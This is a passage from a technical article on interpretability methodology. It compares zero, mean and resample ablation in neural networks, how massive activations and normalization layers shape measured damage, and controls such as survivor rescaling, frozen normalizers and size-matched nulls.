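−E[aΓ] = −E[a]·E[Γ] − Cov(a, Γ)

The product of the two means is the effect of removing the unit's average. The covariance is the effect of removing its variation. Mean ablation keeps the average in place, so to first order it measures only the covariance. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) gives the ratio of the two parts for the features of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites activations as a large set of rarely active features:

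size of covariance part / size of mean part = |corr(a, Γ)| × CV(a) × CV(Γ)

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation divided by the absolute mean. A feature that is on for one input in a hundred, always at the same strength, has a CV of about 10, so the covariance part can easily be the larger one. For a unit that never varies, the CV is zero, and everything that zeroing does comes from the loss of its average.

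### Massive activations

Large language models contain values very close to that extreme. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a handful of entries in the residual stream that are thousands of times larger than the rest. The paper calls an entry a *massive activation* if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude at that layer. The term refers to one number at one token, not a whole channel. Massive activations occur in a few fixed channels at certain tokens, and those channels have ordinary values at other tokens.

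In LLaMA2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, unusually large activations occur in two channels at the starting token and at the first full stop or line break. A short input has at most four of them among some 40,000 entries. Over 100 sequences, the largest averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, while the median magnitude was about 0.2. These large activations appear abruptly in layer 2 and stay almost constant until layer 30.

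Sun and colleagues changed these entries once, in the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the computation run normally. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and average accuracy on five sets of questions.

| Model | Massive activations | Perplexity on WikiText | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| | set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
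| | set to their means | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| | set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| | set to their means | 4.88 | 71.92% |

An experimenter would conclude that these entries are essential after using only zero ablation, or that they do nothing after using only mean ablation. Both results are correct, because the model's performance depends on a very large value in that place but not on the small differences in that value between inputs. Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations act as biases, constants that the model learned to store in the activations of a few unimportant tokens.

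They also zeroed an equal number of entries of about median size, which did no harm. This is a weak control, because those entries were only about 0.2, while the largest are in the hundreds or thousands. Mean ablation controls for size better, because replacing the largest entry with its mean typically changes it by about 141, roughly 700 times the size of a median entry, and the model is unaffected.

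Normalization probably explains much of the collapse. When one or two entries dominate a token's vector, the normalization layer divides by a huge number and outputs almost the same vector for every input. Sun and colleagues found that most attention in later layers goes to these tokens, and that they contribute a nearly constant value to the other tokens. Removing the massive entries shrinks the divisor, which greatly magnifies the rest of the token's vector. Suppose that one entry is 2,560 and the 4,095 others have a root mean square of 0.5. The others then have a combined length of 32, and zeroing the large entry makes them about 80 times larger after RMSNorm, compared with 1.915 times in the six-channel example.

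Removing very large activations does not always damage a model, though. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on many more models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, this time with the special marker that normally opens a model's input. Setting the activations to zero raised perplexity on WikiText from 5.13 to 8,977 in LLaMA-2-7B and from 10.89 to 109.65 in Falcon-7B, but only from 6.38 to 7.09 in Gemma-2-9B. In GPT-2, Phi-2 and OPT-6.7B, it changed perplexity by no more than 0.15. Setting them to their means did almost no harm in any of the models.

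All of these entries met the same definition, so a value can be enormous, nearly constant and still dispensable. Owen and colleagues found no feature that clearly separates the harmful cases from the harmless ones. Damage tended to be worse in models where massive activations rise quickly in the first layers and fall quickly in the last. Gemma-7B's activations followed a different course, yet zeroing the massive ones raised its perplexity to about 10²⁴. A large activation is therefore a reason to check for a size effect, but it doesn't prove that there is one.

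Even if a model depends strongly on these values, keeping them constant may not be ideal. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that tokens with massive activations keep much the same pattern from layer to layer regardless of the input, and that an intervention that loosens this pattern improved performance on several tasks.

### Why zeroing was gentler in convolutional networks

Mean ablation can do more harm than zeroing. In an appendix, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* compares the two in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. The researchers removed more and more feature maps, setting each either to zero or to its average over the training set, computed separately for each position in the map. Zeroing did significantly less damage, so they used it in all their other experiments. They warn that a value far outside a unit's usual range would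 probably hurt performance badly, but they don't explain why the mean was worse than zero.

Studies of transformers usually find the opposite. Li and Janson's results for GPT-2 small suggest that zero ablation did roughly three times as much damage as mean ablation. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) went through the same model from the last layer to the first, deleting each component whose ablation barely changed the output on an acronym-completion task. With zero ablation, they could cut the model by only about 20 percent before accuracy collapsed. With mean ablation, they could delete all but two attention heads, making the model 33 percent smaller, and still get 100 percent test accuracy. They suggest that zeroing a component is more likely than mean ablation to give later components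 inputs outside their normal range.

The difference is hard to explain because there is reason to expect mean ablation to do less damage than zeroing in convolutional networks too. A convolution is a weighted sum, so replacing a feature map with its average leaves the average input to the next layer unchanged, and BatchNorm's stored mean still matches it. Zeroing the map shifts the average input, and BatchNorm does not correct for the shift. Something else must have outweighed this advantage of mean ablation, and there are three main candidates.

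*Speeding up Convolutional Neural Networks By Exploiting the Sparsity of Rectifier Units* (2017) reports that 50 to 95 percent of the outputs of ReLU layers are zero in practice. Zero is the most common value for such a unit, and its mean may be a value it rarely takes.

A unit that is 0 on 80 percent of inputs and 5 on the rest has a mean of 1. Zeroing it changes nothing on 80 percent of inputs and moves it by 5 on the others. Mean ablation moves it by 1 on 80 percent of inputs and by 4 on the others. Mean ablation therefore produces a smaller average squared displacement than zeroing (4 versus 5) but a larger average absolute displacement (1.6 versus 1). If damage grows in proportion to displacement rather than to its square, zeroing does less damage. When a researcher ablates many feature maps together, mean ablation also leaves all of them slightly active at once, a combination that real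 images may never produce.

This explanation fits the result in the appendix, but nobody seems to have tested it by varying sparsity. It must be incomplete, because Amjad and colleagues found mixed results in networks that all used ReLU. They trained small fully connected networks on images of digits and clothing, and could not reproduce a general advantage for zeroing. Whether zeroing was better depended on the activation function, the training method, the layer and the order of removal. Zeroing was usually better in the second layer. The mean was sometimes better in the first layer, where the difference was very small.

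Dropout is a training method that sets randomly chosen units to zero at every step, so the network learns to work with some units at zero. Amjad and colleagues found good evidence that it matters. In ReLU networks trained with dropout, zeroing was the gentler removal method, by a wide margin in the second layer. In networks trained with a penalty on large weights, the results were mixed.

Dropout is a less likely explanation of the original finding. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* mentions dropout only for its fully connected networks on MNIST, not for the convolutional networks in which it compared ablating to zero with ablating to the mean. Dropout also differs from ablation because it usually multiplies the remaining units by 1/(1 − p) during training, where p is the fraction set to zero, as *Why Not to Use Zero Imputation?* (2019) explains. If half the units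 are off, the others double. An ordinary ablation test leaves the remaining units unscaled, so the network receives a weaker signal than it did in training.

Zeroing a unit adds μ² to the average squared displacement that mean ablation gives, where μ is the unit's mean. Zeroing should therefore do more damage than mean ablation when the mean is large compared with the unit's spread. For the largest massive activation in LLaMA2-7B, zeroing gives an average squared displacement about 330 times that of mean ablation, and the difference in damage is just as extreme.

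If this explanation is right, mean and zero ablation should differ little for units with means near zero, even in a transformer. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) studies individual attention-head coordinates, most of which vary roughly symmetrically around zero. When a random half of these coordinates were ablated in the language model Mistral 7B, next-token accuracy fell from 60.1 percent to 49.7 percent with mean ablation and 48.0 percent with zero ablation. In an image transformer, accuracy was 48.7 percent with both methods.

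This is the best-supported explanation of why results in transformers tend to favour mean ablation, although Owen and colleagues found massive activations that were harmless to remove even though their means were also far from zero. A large displacement does damage only if later layers depend on the value.

Pochinkov and colleagues also tried a replacement that could reconcile the convolutional and transformer results. They set each unit to its *peak*, the value it takes most often, on the theory that a unit has a default value and that moving it away from that value adds noise. The peak is zero for a sparse ReLU unit and should be close to the mean for a massive activation. With half the coordinates ablated, the peak gave the best accuracy in Mistral (51.3 percent) and in the text model RoBERTa, though in RoBERTa it was worse than zero or the mean with 90 percent ablated. They didn't test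 convolutional networks, where the theory predicts that the peak would match zero.

In the same study, resample ablation reduced Mistral's accuracy to between 18 and 27 percent, far lower than zero or mean ablation did. Pochinkov and colleagues took the substitute activations from runs on random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text, whereas Li and Janson took theirs from other sentences of the same task and found that, for the median component, this did less harm than zeroing. A report of a resampling test therefore needs to specify where the substitute inputs came from, just as a report of mean ablation needs to specify which inputs the mean covers and whether each unit has its own mean. The study of grammar described earlier used one mean for all units, which is a different intervention from replacing each unit's activation with its own mean.

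### How rescaling changes the output

The last normalization layer of a language model comes just before the *logits*, the scores of the possible next tokens, are computed, so an ablation that changes this layer's divisor changes every logit. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive the size of the change for the simplest case, a head in the last layer whose output goes only into the final residual stream.

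Let r be the final residual stream, S the divisor in the normalization layer, and u the weights that read out the logit of the correct token. If the other constants in LayerNorm are folded into the weights,

logit = u·r / S

The head's *direct effect* is its own share of this logit, u·H / S, where H is the head's output. Ablation changes that output by ΔH and the divisor from S to S′, so the new logit is

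logit′ = u·(r + ΔH) / S′ = (S/S′) × (u·r / S) + (S/S′) × (u·ΔH / S)

The quantity u·r / S is the old logit, and u·ΔH / S is the change in the head's direct effect, ΔDE, measured with the old divisor. Subtracting the old logit gives

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

If the divisor stays the same, S/S′ is 1 and the logit changes by exactly ΔDE. If the ablation reduces the norm of the residual stream, S/S′ exceeds 1 and the remaining logit grows. This partly makes up for the loss of the head, so Rushing and Nanda count it as a form of *self-repair*, the tendency of later parts of a network to compensate for an ablation.

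The six-channel vector can be used to check the formula. Let the logit be the sum of the first two channels after RMSNorm, which is (8 + 3)/3.83, or 2.87. The first channel's direct effect is 8/3.83, or 2.09, so zeroing it would lower the logit by 2.09 if the RMS stayed at 3.83. But the RMS falls to 2, so the new logit is 3/2, or 1.5. The logit falls by only 1.37 because rescaling offsets about a third of the channel's direct effect. The formula gives the same change, 0.915 × 2.87 − 1.915 × 2.09 = −1.37.

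Suppose the logit now depends only on the second channel. The first channel then has no direct effect on the logit, but zeroing that channel still raises the logit from 0.78 to 1.5.

Much smaller changes in scale matter when the logit is large. If the logit is 10, a head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio is 1.02, ablating the head lowers the logit by 0.31 instead of 0.5. At a ratio of 1.05, the logit falls by only 0.025, because rescaling adds 0.5 and losing the head subtracts 1.05 × 0.5, or 0.525. At that ratio, ablating a head with a direct effect below about 0.48 would raise the logit.

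Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio of the intact divisor to the ablated one for one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. They used a million tokens of text and kept the 2 percent on which the head had the largest direct effect. The ratio exceeded 1 on 90.66 percent of these tokens under resample ablation, 98.75 percent under mean ablation and 100 percent under zero ablation.

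Resampling preserves a head's typical size, so it may seem odd that it also shortens the residual stream. The reason is probably alignment. If r₀ is everything in the stream except the head's output H, then

‖r₀ + H‖² = ‖r₀‖² + 2 r₀·H + ‖H‖²

When the head and the other components promote the same token, r₀·H is positive and adds to the length. An output from an unrelated input may be just as long, but it is unlikely to point the same way, so the middle term is usually close to zero. Selecting tokens with a large direct effect favours cases where r₀·H is positive. Rushing and Nanda also chose this head because it shows the effect well, so the three percentages are not typical of heads or tokens in general.

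In Pythia-160M, attention and the MLP in the same layer run in parallel, so the final normalization is the only later component that a last-layer head affects. Any self-repair after ablating such a head must therefore come from that normalization. For one last-layer head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been contributing positively to that logit.

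For other heads and models, Rushing and Nanda estimated normalization's contribution by subtracting the changes in all later heads and MLPs from the total self-repair. They divided this contribution by the head's direct effect on each token, and capped the result at 0 and 100 percent because the uncapped ratios were too extreme to average. They report that normalization accounts for perhaps 30 percent, but the measurements support the existence of the effect much better than its exact size. They describe the 30 percent in some places as a share of the self-repair and in others as a share of the direct effect. They also note that, because of the cap, the figure could partly reflect normalization outweighing the whole direct effect on about 30 percent of tokens.

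Zeroing doesn't always change the scale the most, so the change has to be measured for each unit. In GPT-2 small, zeroing one head in the last layer had an extreme effect on the normalization divisor, but zero, mean and resample ablation had similar effects for another head in that layer. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation, or keeping the divisor at its original value during the ablation.

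## Keeping the signal's size fixed after removal

Zeroing a large channel also changes the size of the signal. A *norm-preserving control* is a version of the ablation that holds one specified measure of that size fixed, so a change in it can't explain the damage. No control can remove the channel and leave everything else unchanged, so the experimenter has to decide which change in size is probably causing the damage and accept that preventing it will disturb something else.

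### Three controls

Let x be the intact activation vector, x_S the part an experimenter removes and x_R the survivors.

*Survivor rescaling* sets the removed channels to zero and multiplies every survivor by the same factor,

c = ‖x‖ / ‖x_R‖

This returns the state norm to its original value. The survivors keep their proportions to one another, but all of them grow.

A *frozen normalizer* also sets the removed channels to zero, but divides by the root mean square of the intact vector:

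yᵢ = gᵢ xᵢ / RMS(x) for survivors, and yᵢ = 0 for removed channels

After the normalization layer, the remaining units have the same values as in the intact network, but the layer's full output vector has a smaller norm.

*Equal-norm replacement* puts a scrambled pattern r of the same length in place of the removed values, so that ‖r‖ = ‖x_S‖. The state norm and the survivors both stay as they were, usually at the price of a larger displacement. Zeroing moves the vector by ‖x_S‖, whereas replacement moves it by

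‖x_S − r‖ = ‖x_S‖ × √(2 − 2 cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the old pattern and the new one. With many removed channels, a random pattern of positive and negative values is nearly at right angles to the old one, which makes the displacement about 1.41 times that of zeroing.

With a single channel, the only other value of the same size is the negative of the original. The table shows the controls applied to the first channel of x = (8, 3, 3, 2, 1, 1).

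| Intervention | Vector afterwards | State norm | Displacement | Survivors after RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain zeroing | (0, 3, 3, 2, 1, 1) | 4.90 | 8 | × 1.915 |
| Survivor rescaling | (0, 5.74, 5.74, 3.83, 1.91, 1.91) | 9.38 | 9.17 | × 1.915 |
| Frozen normalizer | (0, 3, 3, 2, 1, 1) | 4.90 | 8 | unchanged |
| Sign flip | (−8, 3, 3, 2, 1, 1) | 9.38 | 16 | unchanged |

Rescaling moves the first channel by 8 and the remaining channels together by 0.915 × 4.90, or 4.48, so the total displacement is √(8² + 4.48²) = 9.17. Rescaling moves any vector further than plain zeroing does, but at most 1.41 times as far.

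The sign flip is a poor ablation because the flipped value still varies with the input, and −8 may push the later layers strongly toward the opposite of whatever 8 indicated. In Li and Janson's terms, most of the damage from a flip could come from spoofing rather than deletion.

Keeping the norm fixed is also not enough for LayerNorm, because the mean can still change. The flip lowers the example's mean from 3 to 0.33 and raises its standard deviation from 2.38 to 3.82, so an untouched channel with the value 3 is normalized to 0.70 instead of 0. An experimenter who removes several channels can avoid this by shuffling their values among themselves, which changes neither the sum nor the sum of squares. Swapping the first two channels gives (3, 8, 3, 2, 1, 1). The displacement is 7.07, smaller than the 8.54 from zeroing both, because the values are all positive and the shuffled pattern still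 overlaps a good deal with the original.

All three controls retain some information about the removed channels, because the factor c, the frozen divisor and the length of the scrambled pattern each depend on how large the removed values were on the current input. If the first channel were 4 instead of 8, the frozen divisor would be 2.58 instead of 3.83, and a remaining channel with the value 3 would leave RMSNorm as 1.16 instead of 0.78. Later layers could in principle use that difference. Taking the factor or divisor from an average over many inputs prevents this, but then the control holds the size fixed only on average.

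### Where rescaling takes effect

RMSNorm and LayerNorm ignore the overall scale of their input, so they almost entirely cancel any rescaling of the surviving units applied just before them. The cancellation is not exact because both add a tiny constant inside the divisor. In the example, RMSNorm outputs (1.5, 1.5, 1, 0.5, 0.5) for the survivors with or without rescaling. Even after plain zeroing, the module that takes the normalized vector as input receives a vector of the usual length.

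The factor still acts through the *skip path*, the route by which the residual stream bypasses each module. Most current language models normalize a copy of the stream, pass the copy through a module, and add the result to the original stream. Write z for the stream after zeroing, N for the normalization and f for the module. The stream after the module is then

plain zeroing: z + f(N(z))

survivor rescaling: c·z + f(N(z))

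The module adds the same vector in both cases, but to streams of different lengths. Suppose that vector has length 3. It is 32 percent as long as the intact stream (9.38), 61 percent as long as the zeroed stream (4.90), and 32 percent as long as the rescaled one. Later normalization layers ignore the overall scale, so dividing the whole stream by c makes no difference to them:

c·z + f(N(z)) has the same effect as z + f(N(z)) / c

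The same reasoning applies to every later module, so survivor rescaling is equivalent to plain zeroing with the outputs of all later modules divided by c. It can show whether the damage arose because those outputs were too large relative to the shortened stream, but not whether the enlarged survivors disrupted the next module, because that module receives them at the same size with or without rescaling.

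Some transformers normalize after the addition instead of before the module. In these models, the skip path also runs through the normalization layer, so rescaling just before that layer has no effect.

BatchNorm layers that use stored statistics don't cancel the rescaling factor. Suppose the second channel has a stored mean of 3 and a stored standard deviation of 1. BatchNorm turns its value of 3 into 0, both in the intact network and after an experimenter zeroes the first channel. Survivor rescaling raises the value to 5.74, which BatchNorm turns into 2.74, almost three standard deviations above the mean. In such a network, plain zeroing leaves the survivors' normalized values unchanged, just as a frozen normalizer would, while survivor rescaling changes them. A network trained with dropout may tolerate this change better, because dropout usually enlarges the remaining units during training.

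### Rescaling layers and connections

There seems to be no published comparison, on ranked channels, neurons or attention heads, between plain zeroing and zeroing followed by rescaling the units that remain, though one could easily be in an appendix under another name. The closest work is on making networks smaller or reducing the compute needed to run them.

At the level of single activations, *Motivating Next-Gen Accelerators with Flexible (N:M) Activation Sparsity* (2025) describes a correction that zeroes part of a token's activation vector and multiplies the rest by

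ν = √(variance before zeroing / variance after zeroing)

Restoring the variance is not the same as restoring the norm. In the six-channel example, it gives ν = 2.15 rather than 1.915, and the state norm overshoots to 10.55. The correction is meant to reduce the error from skipping part of the computation, not to test whether the zeroed activations mattered.

In *Prune&Comp*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rescaled the residual stream after removing whole layers from language models. Every layer they examined in LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-3-8B increases the average size of the stream, one early layer by more than 70 percent. Removing a layer therefore leaves the later ones with a smaller stream than they normally receive. To correct for this, the researchers used 128 text sequences to estimate the ratio of each layer's output size to its input size, and multiplied the stream by that ratio where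 the layer had been.

Removing 7 of the 32 layers of LLaMA-3-8B raised perplexity on WikiText from 6.14 to 57.76, but only to 35.38 with rescaling. Rescaling undid 43 percent of the added perplexity, or about 22 percent of the added loss (the logarithm of perplexity). Normalization cancels the rescaling factor at each module's input, so this improvement must have come through the skip path. The size of the stream caused a good part of the damage, but most of the damage remained after rescaling.

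The paper's most striking improvement, an average perplexity of 16 instead of 513 after removing five layers, can't be attributed to rescaling alone. The full method also ranks the layers again after each removal, so it may delete different layers from those deleted in the comparison. All of these tests removed the layers ranked as least important, so they don't show how much rescaling would help after removing the top-ranked ones.

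Rescaling had the opposite effect in a study of recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves at every time step. In *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations*, Senthil and Chaudhuri (2026) trained these networks on eight cognitive tasks, such as remembering a stimulus or estimating an interval, and removed the weakest connections without retraining. They measured *task retention*, the accuracy of the pruned network relative to the intact one, and averaged it over pruning levels from 10 to 80 percent of connections.

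| Treatment of the surviving connections | Average task retention |
|---|---|
| Left as they were | 0.69 |
| Multiplied to restore the total absolute weight | 0.352 |
| Divided by the share of connections left | 0.081 |

The last treatment doubles every remaining weight after half of the connections are removed. This overcorrects because the weakest half holds less than half of the total weight. But restoring the total exactly also cut retention by about half, and restoring each neuron's incoming total separately did no better (0.351). This is probably because a recurrent network reapplies the enlarged weights at every step, so activity can grow out of control.

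Rescaling is not always harmful in these networks. In another test, Senthil and Chaudhuri kept connections at random, with stronger ones more likely to stay, and divided each surviving weight by its probability of being kept. Retention was 0.168 higher than when they simply removed the weakest connections. A related method, which also accounts for how the activity of two neurons varies together, improved further when they limited how much any one connection could grow. The result therefore depends on which surviving connections grow and by how much, as well as on whether the total returns to its original value.

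These experiments restored the total weight of connections rather than the norm of an activation vector, so they can't be used to predict what rescaling the survivors would do to ranked channels. They do show that a control for size can do more damage than the removal it accompanies. If rescaling restores performance, lost size was probably part of the cause. If it doesn't, performance may have depended on what the removed units encoded, or the enlarged survivors may have done harm. To help tell these explanations apart, the experimenter can also multiply the survivors by c while leaving the tested channel in place, which gives (8, 5.74, 5.74, 3.83, 1.91, 1.91) in the example, and measure the harm from enlargement alone.

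### Freezing the normalizer

Freezing the normalizer's divisor at its value from the intact run avoids scaling up the remaining components, and for single attention heads, whether the divisor is frozen or recomputed can make a large difference to the measured effect. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) used two methods to estimate the direct effect of every head in GPT-2 small on the logit of the correct token. In the first, they subtracted the head's output from the final residual stream and recomputed LayerNorm's divisor. In the second, they calculated the head's contribution with the divisor from the intact run. The two estimates differed, on average, by 49 percent of the average size of the effect (95 percent confidence interval, 30 to 66 percent). They were identical in a version of the model without LayerNorm.

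That comparison covers only the last normalization layer. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, froze the divisor at several points inside a model while deleting its largest activations. Their models combine *full attention*, which compares each token with all earlier ones, and *linear attention*, which requires less computation and summarizes earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory. In such models, massive activations peak just before each full-attention layer.

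Su and colleagues used two models, with a nominal 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters, in which one layer in three uses full attention. At the input to each full-attention layer, they zeroed the four largest entries of the first token's vector. They then either let RMSNorm compute its divisor from the altered vector or kept the divisor from just before the zeroing. They left the rest of the computation unchanged. The models had to find facts in a passage. In two tasks (FDA and SWDE) they had to extract a particular field from a document, and in the other two (SQuAD and NQ) they had to complete a statement.

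The last column gives the share of the loss that freezing undid, calculated from the other three.

| Model | Task | Intact | Zeroed | Zeroed, frozen normalizer | Share of loss undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 340M | FDA | 38.28% | 2.34% | 7.03% | 13% |
| | SWDE | 30.47% | 2.34% | 29.69% | 97% |
| | SQuAD | 27.34% | 10.16% | 14.84% | 27% |
| | NQ | 19.53% | 3.12% | 9.38% | 38% |
| | Average | 28.91% | 4.49% | 15.23% | 44% |
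| 1.3B | FDA | 64.84% | 16.41% | 10.94% | −11% |
| | SWDE | 53.12% | 41.41% | 19.53% | −187% |
| | SQuAD | 43.75% | 46.09% | 37.50% | no loss to undo |
| | NQ | 26.56% | 11.72% | 21.09% | 63% |
| | Average | 47.07% | 28.91% | 22.27% | −37% |

On FDA, the smaller model lost 35.94 points and freezing restored 4.69, so the immediate enlargement of the survivors accounts for about 13 percent of the loss. This figure is unreliable because it depends on few answers. If each task had 128 questions, which fits the scores, freezing raised the smaller model from three right answers to nine. The figure is also unrepresentative, since freezing undid nearly all of the loss on SWDE and 44 percent of the average loss.

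In the larger model, freezing the divisor made the average worse. Letting the divisor shrink must have given some protection there, as it did for the last-layer heads that Rushing and Nanda studied. Freezing may also have hurt because it leaves a very short vector. The combined length of the next four largest entries was typically only 7 percent of that of the deleted entries in the smaller model and 17 percent in the larger. Dividing the remaining entries by a number that still includes the deleted ones may give the attention module a far weaker signal for that token than it ever received in training.

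The negative shares also show why "explains 13 percent" is imprecise. Freezing replaces one abnormal input (survivors too large) with another (total too small), rather than removing one cause from a sum of separate causes. The model may perform better with either input.

Su and colleagues conclude that normalization affects the result of the deletion but does not account for all of the damage. This is sound, because the average stayed well below the intact score in both models even with the divisor frozen. But the four entries may supply a large constant, as massive activations do in LLaMA2-7B, rather than information about the input. Deleting them would remove that constant even with the divisor frozen.

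The study's mean-replacement test doesn't settle this. It lowered the average to 21.88 percent in both models, whereas Sun and colleagues found that replacing massive activations with their means did no harm. The results may differ because Su and colleagues averaged each entry over all the tokens of a prompt. Massive activations occur at only a few tokens, so this mean was probably much smaller than the value it replaced. Zeroing four random entries did almost no harm (the averages were 29.30 and 47.07 percent), but those entries were also much smaller than the massive activations. Su and colleagues looked for four other entries with a combined length within 5 percent of the deleted entries' combined length, and found none at any of the 4,096 places they searched in each model.

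Reports of a frozen normalizer should specify where and when it was frozen. Su and colleagues froze the divisor only at the layers where they deleted entries, whereas *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) freezes it at every LayerNorm in GPT-2 small to test whether other heads still compensate. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) uses the name "Layernorm Freeze" for a different method, which holds the divisor constant only while computing gradients. This changes the importance score but not the network's forward computation.

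Recomputing the divisor is sometimes better. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes zeroing the output of all modules after a given layer in a chess-playing network to examine what the network represents up to that point. It computes the normalization statistics from the altered activations, since the old divisor would belong to a very different vector after such a large removal.

### Flattening a neuron's weights

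An experimenter can also keep a neuron active at its usual strength and scramble what it contributes. Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026), in *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, do this by editing weights. Each MLP neuron has a column of output weights w, one for every channel of the residual stream, and it adds its activation times this column to the stream. Their *crushing* edit gives every weight in the column the same magnitude and keeps its sign:

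ŵᵢ = sign(wᵢ) × mean(|w|)

The neuron still raises and lowers the same channels, and the summed magnitude of its weights doesn't change. But it no longer affects some channels more strongly than others.

Crushing preserves a column's summed magnitude but not always its norm. For example, it turns a column of weights (8, 3, 3, 2, 1, 1) into (3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3), which keeps the sum at 18 but reduces the norm from 9.38 to 7.35. The norm falls for every column whose weights differ in magnitude, by about 20 percent if the weights follow a bell curve around zero. The crushed column also keeps much of its old direction (the cosine of the angle between the two columns is 0.78 here), because the signs alone determine a good deal of it.

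Crushing removes w − ŵ, which is perpendicular to the part it keeps, so the edit amounts to a partial ablation. In the example, it removes 34 of the 88 units of squared length. A neuron's contribution therefore loses both fine structure and size, and the loss of size could cause some of the damage. Multiplying the crushed column by RMS(w)/mean(|w|), which is 1.28 in the example, would restore its length.

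Shreyas and colleagues used the edit to look for neurons that help language models to answer multiple-choice medical questions. They crushed one column at a time and measured how much the logit of the correct answer fell relative to that of the strongest wrong one. Columns with uneven weights change more when crushed, since the displacement is

‖ŵ − w‖ = √d × (standard deviation of |w|)

where d is the number of weights. This could have produced a ranking by displacement, so they checked, and found that the damage had a rank correlation of at most 0.24 with the unevenness of the weights in any model. That is good evidence that the size of the edit doesn't determine the ranking. Their random comparison columns matched the selected ones only in number, so differences in layer or in weight norm could still contribute.

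Crushing and ablation can lead to different conclusions about the same neurons. In two of the models, crushing the selected neurons on average widened the correct answer's lead on PubMedQA, another set of medical questions, so the exact pattern of their weights seemed to reduce that lead. But ablating the whole group by setting its activations to their means did not raise accuracy on PubMedQA in either model, and lowered it by 3.3 points in one. The crushing test edits single neurons and measures the margin on questions the model already gets right, while the ablation test changes the whole group and counts correct answers on all questions. Crushing shows only whether the model depends on the exact pattern of a neuron's weights, not whether it needs the neuron at all.

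### When size is the function

All of these controls hold the signal's size fixed, but the network may sometimes use that size. If a unit works by changing the length of the residual stream, holding the length fixed removes the effect the experimenter is looking for, and the unit will wrongly appear unimportant.

The clearest example is *confidence neurons*, which Stolfo and colleagues described in 2024. These neurons in the last MLP have large output weights but change all the logits by about the same amount. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. But an active confidence neuron also increases the norm of the residual stream, so the final LayerNorm divides by a larger number. This moves the logits closer together and makes the model less certain. If two candidate tokens have logits of 4 and 2, the first gets a probability of 0.88. Dividing both logits by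 1.25 lowers that to 0.83 without changing which token is more likely.

Baroni and colleagues tested this mechanism by removing LayerNorm. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models while replacing each layer's divisor, one layer at a time, with a fixed number. GPT-2 medium ended with a loss of 2.764, slightly higher than the 2.739 it reached after the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning. They then set each of the three strongest confidence neurons to its mean. The loss rose in the original model but did not change in the model without LayerNorm.

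The ordinary fine-tuned model weakens this result somewhat. It kept LayerNorm, yet setting the same neurons to their means raised its loss much less than it raised the original model's, so fine-tuning alone accounts for part of the change. But the effect disappeared completely only in the model without LayerNorm, as expected if the neurons act through LayerNorm's divisor. That model was also more confident in its predictions overall, although Baroni and colleagues suspect that other changes contributed to its confidence.

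So a frozen normalizer would make a confidence neuron look almost useless, even though the ordinary network relies on it. The objection is right that calling the neuron useless would be a mistake, but the mistake would be in interpreting the result, not in the control. Plain ablation shows that the network does worse without the neuron. If freezing the divisor removes the damage, the neuron's effect travels through the divisor. That is consistent with the network needing the neuron, but it counts against the claim that the neuron matters because it encodes a particular fact about the input that later weights read out directly.

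Zeroing any large channel changes the normalizer's divisor, whether or not the channel's function is to set it. If the damage disappears when the divisor is frozen, the channel could be a confidence neuron, or it could just be large and constant. Mean ablation can distinguish these cases because it removes only the channel's variation. It was harmless for the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B, but it raises the loss when applied to confidence neurons. If mean ablation of a unit does damage when the divisor is recomputed but not when it is frozen, the unit is passing information about the input through the divisor.

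Even then, the finding applies only to the network as trained. In the GPT-2 models with LayerNorm, the norm of the first token's vector grows from about 500 to 3,600 in an early layer. In the models fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm, it stays between about 300 and 500 throughout. Yet the share of attention heads that give at least 30 percent of their attention to the first token fell only from 55.3 to 45.3 percent, so most of the behavior that accompanies the huge vector remained without it. An extra penalty on uneven vector lengths during fine-tuning probably caused part of the change in norm, although Baroni and colleagues saw the same shift in runs without the penalty.

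## Comparing removal with a change of the same size

Survivor rescaling restores the activation vector's length but moves the vector further from its original value than plain zeroing does. A *size-matched null* instead keeps the size of the change the same as in the ablation. The experimenter takes the change that the ablation makes, scrambles it so that it no longer corresponds to what the unit computed, and adds the result at the same place in the network. If this does as much damage as the ablation, the ablation's damage is no evidence that the unit's content mattered, because a meaningless change of the same size was enough to cause it.

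### Building the null

Let x be the activation vector and x̃ the vector after the ablation. The ablation adds the change

Δ = x̃ − x

In each removed channel, Δ is −xᵢ if the ablation sets channels to zero and μᵢ − xᵢ if it sets them to their means. Δ is 0 in all the other channels.

Kousar and Zia scrambled Δ in two ways. Their *shuffled null* moves the entries of Δ to other channels according to a random permutation Π, so the network receives x + ΠΔ. Their *sign-flip null* leaves every entry in its channel but multiplies it by +1 or −1 at random. Both preserve the sum of squared entries, and therefore the displacement. They drew each permutation or set of signs once per block and used it at every position in every image.

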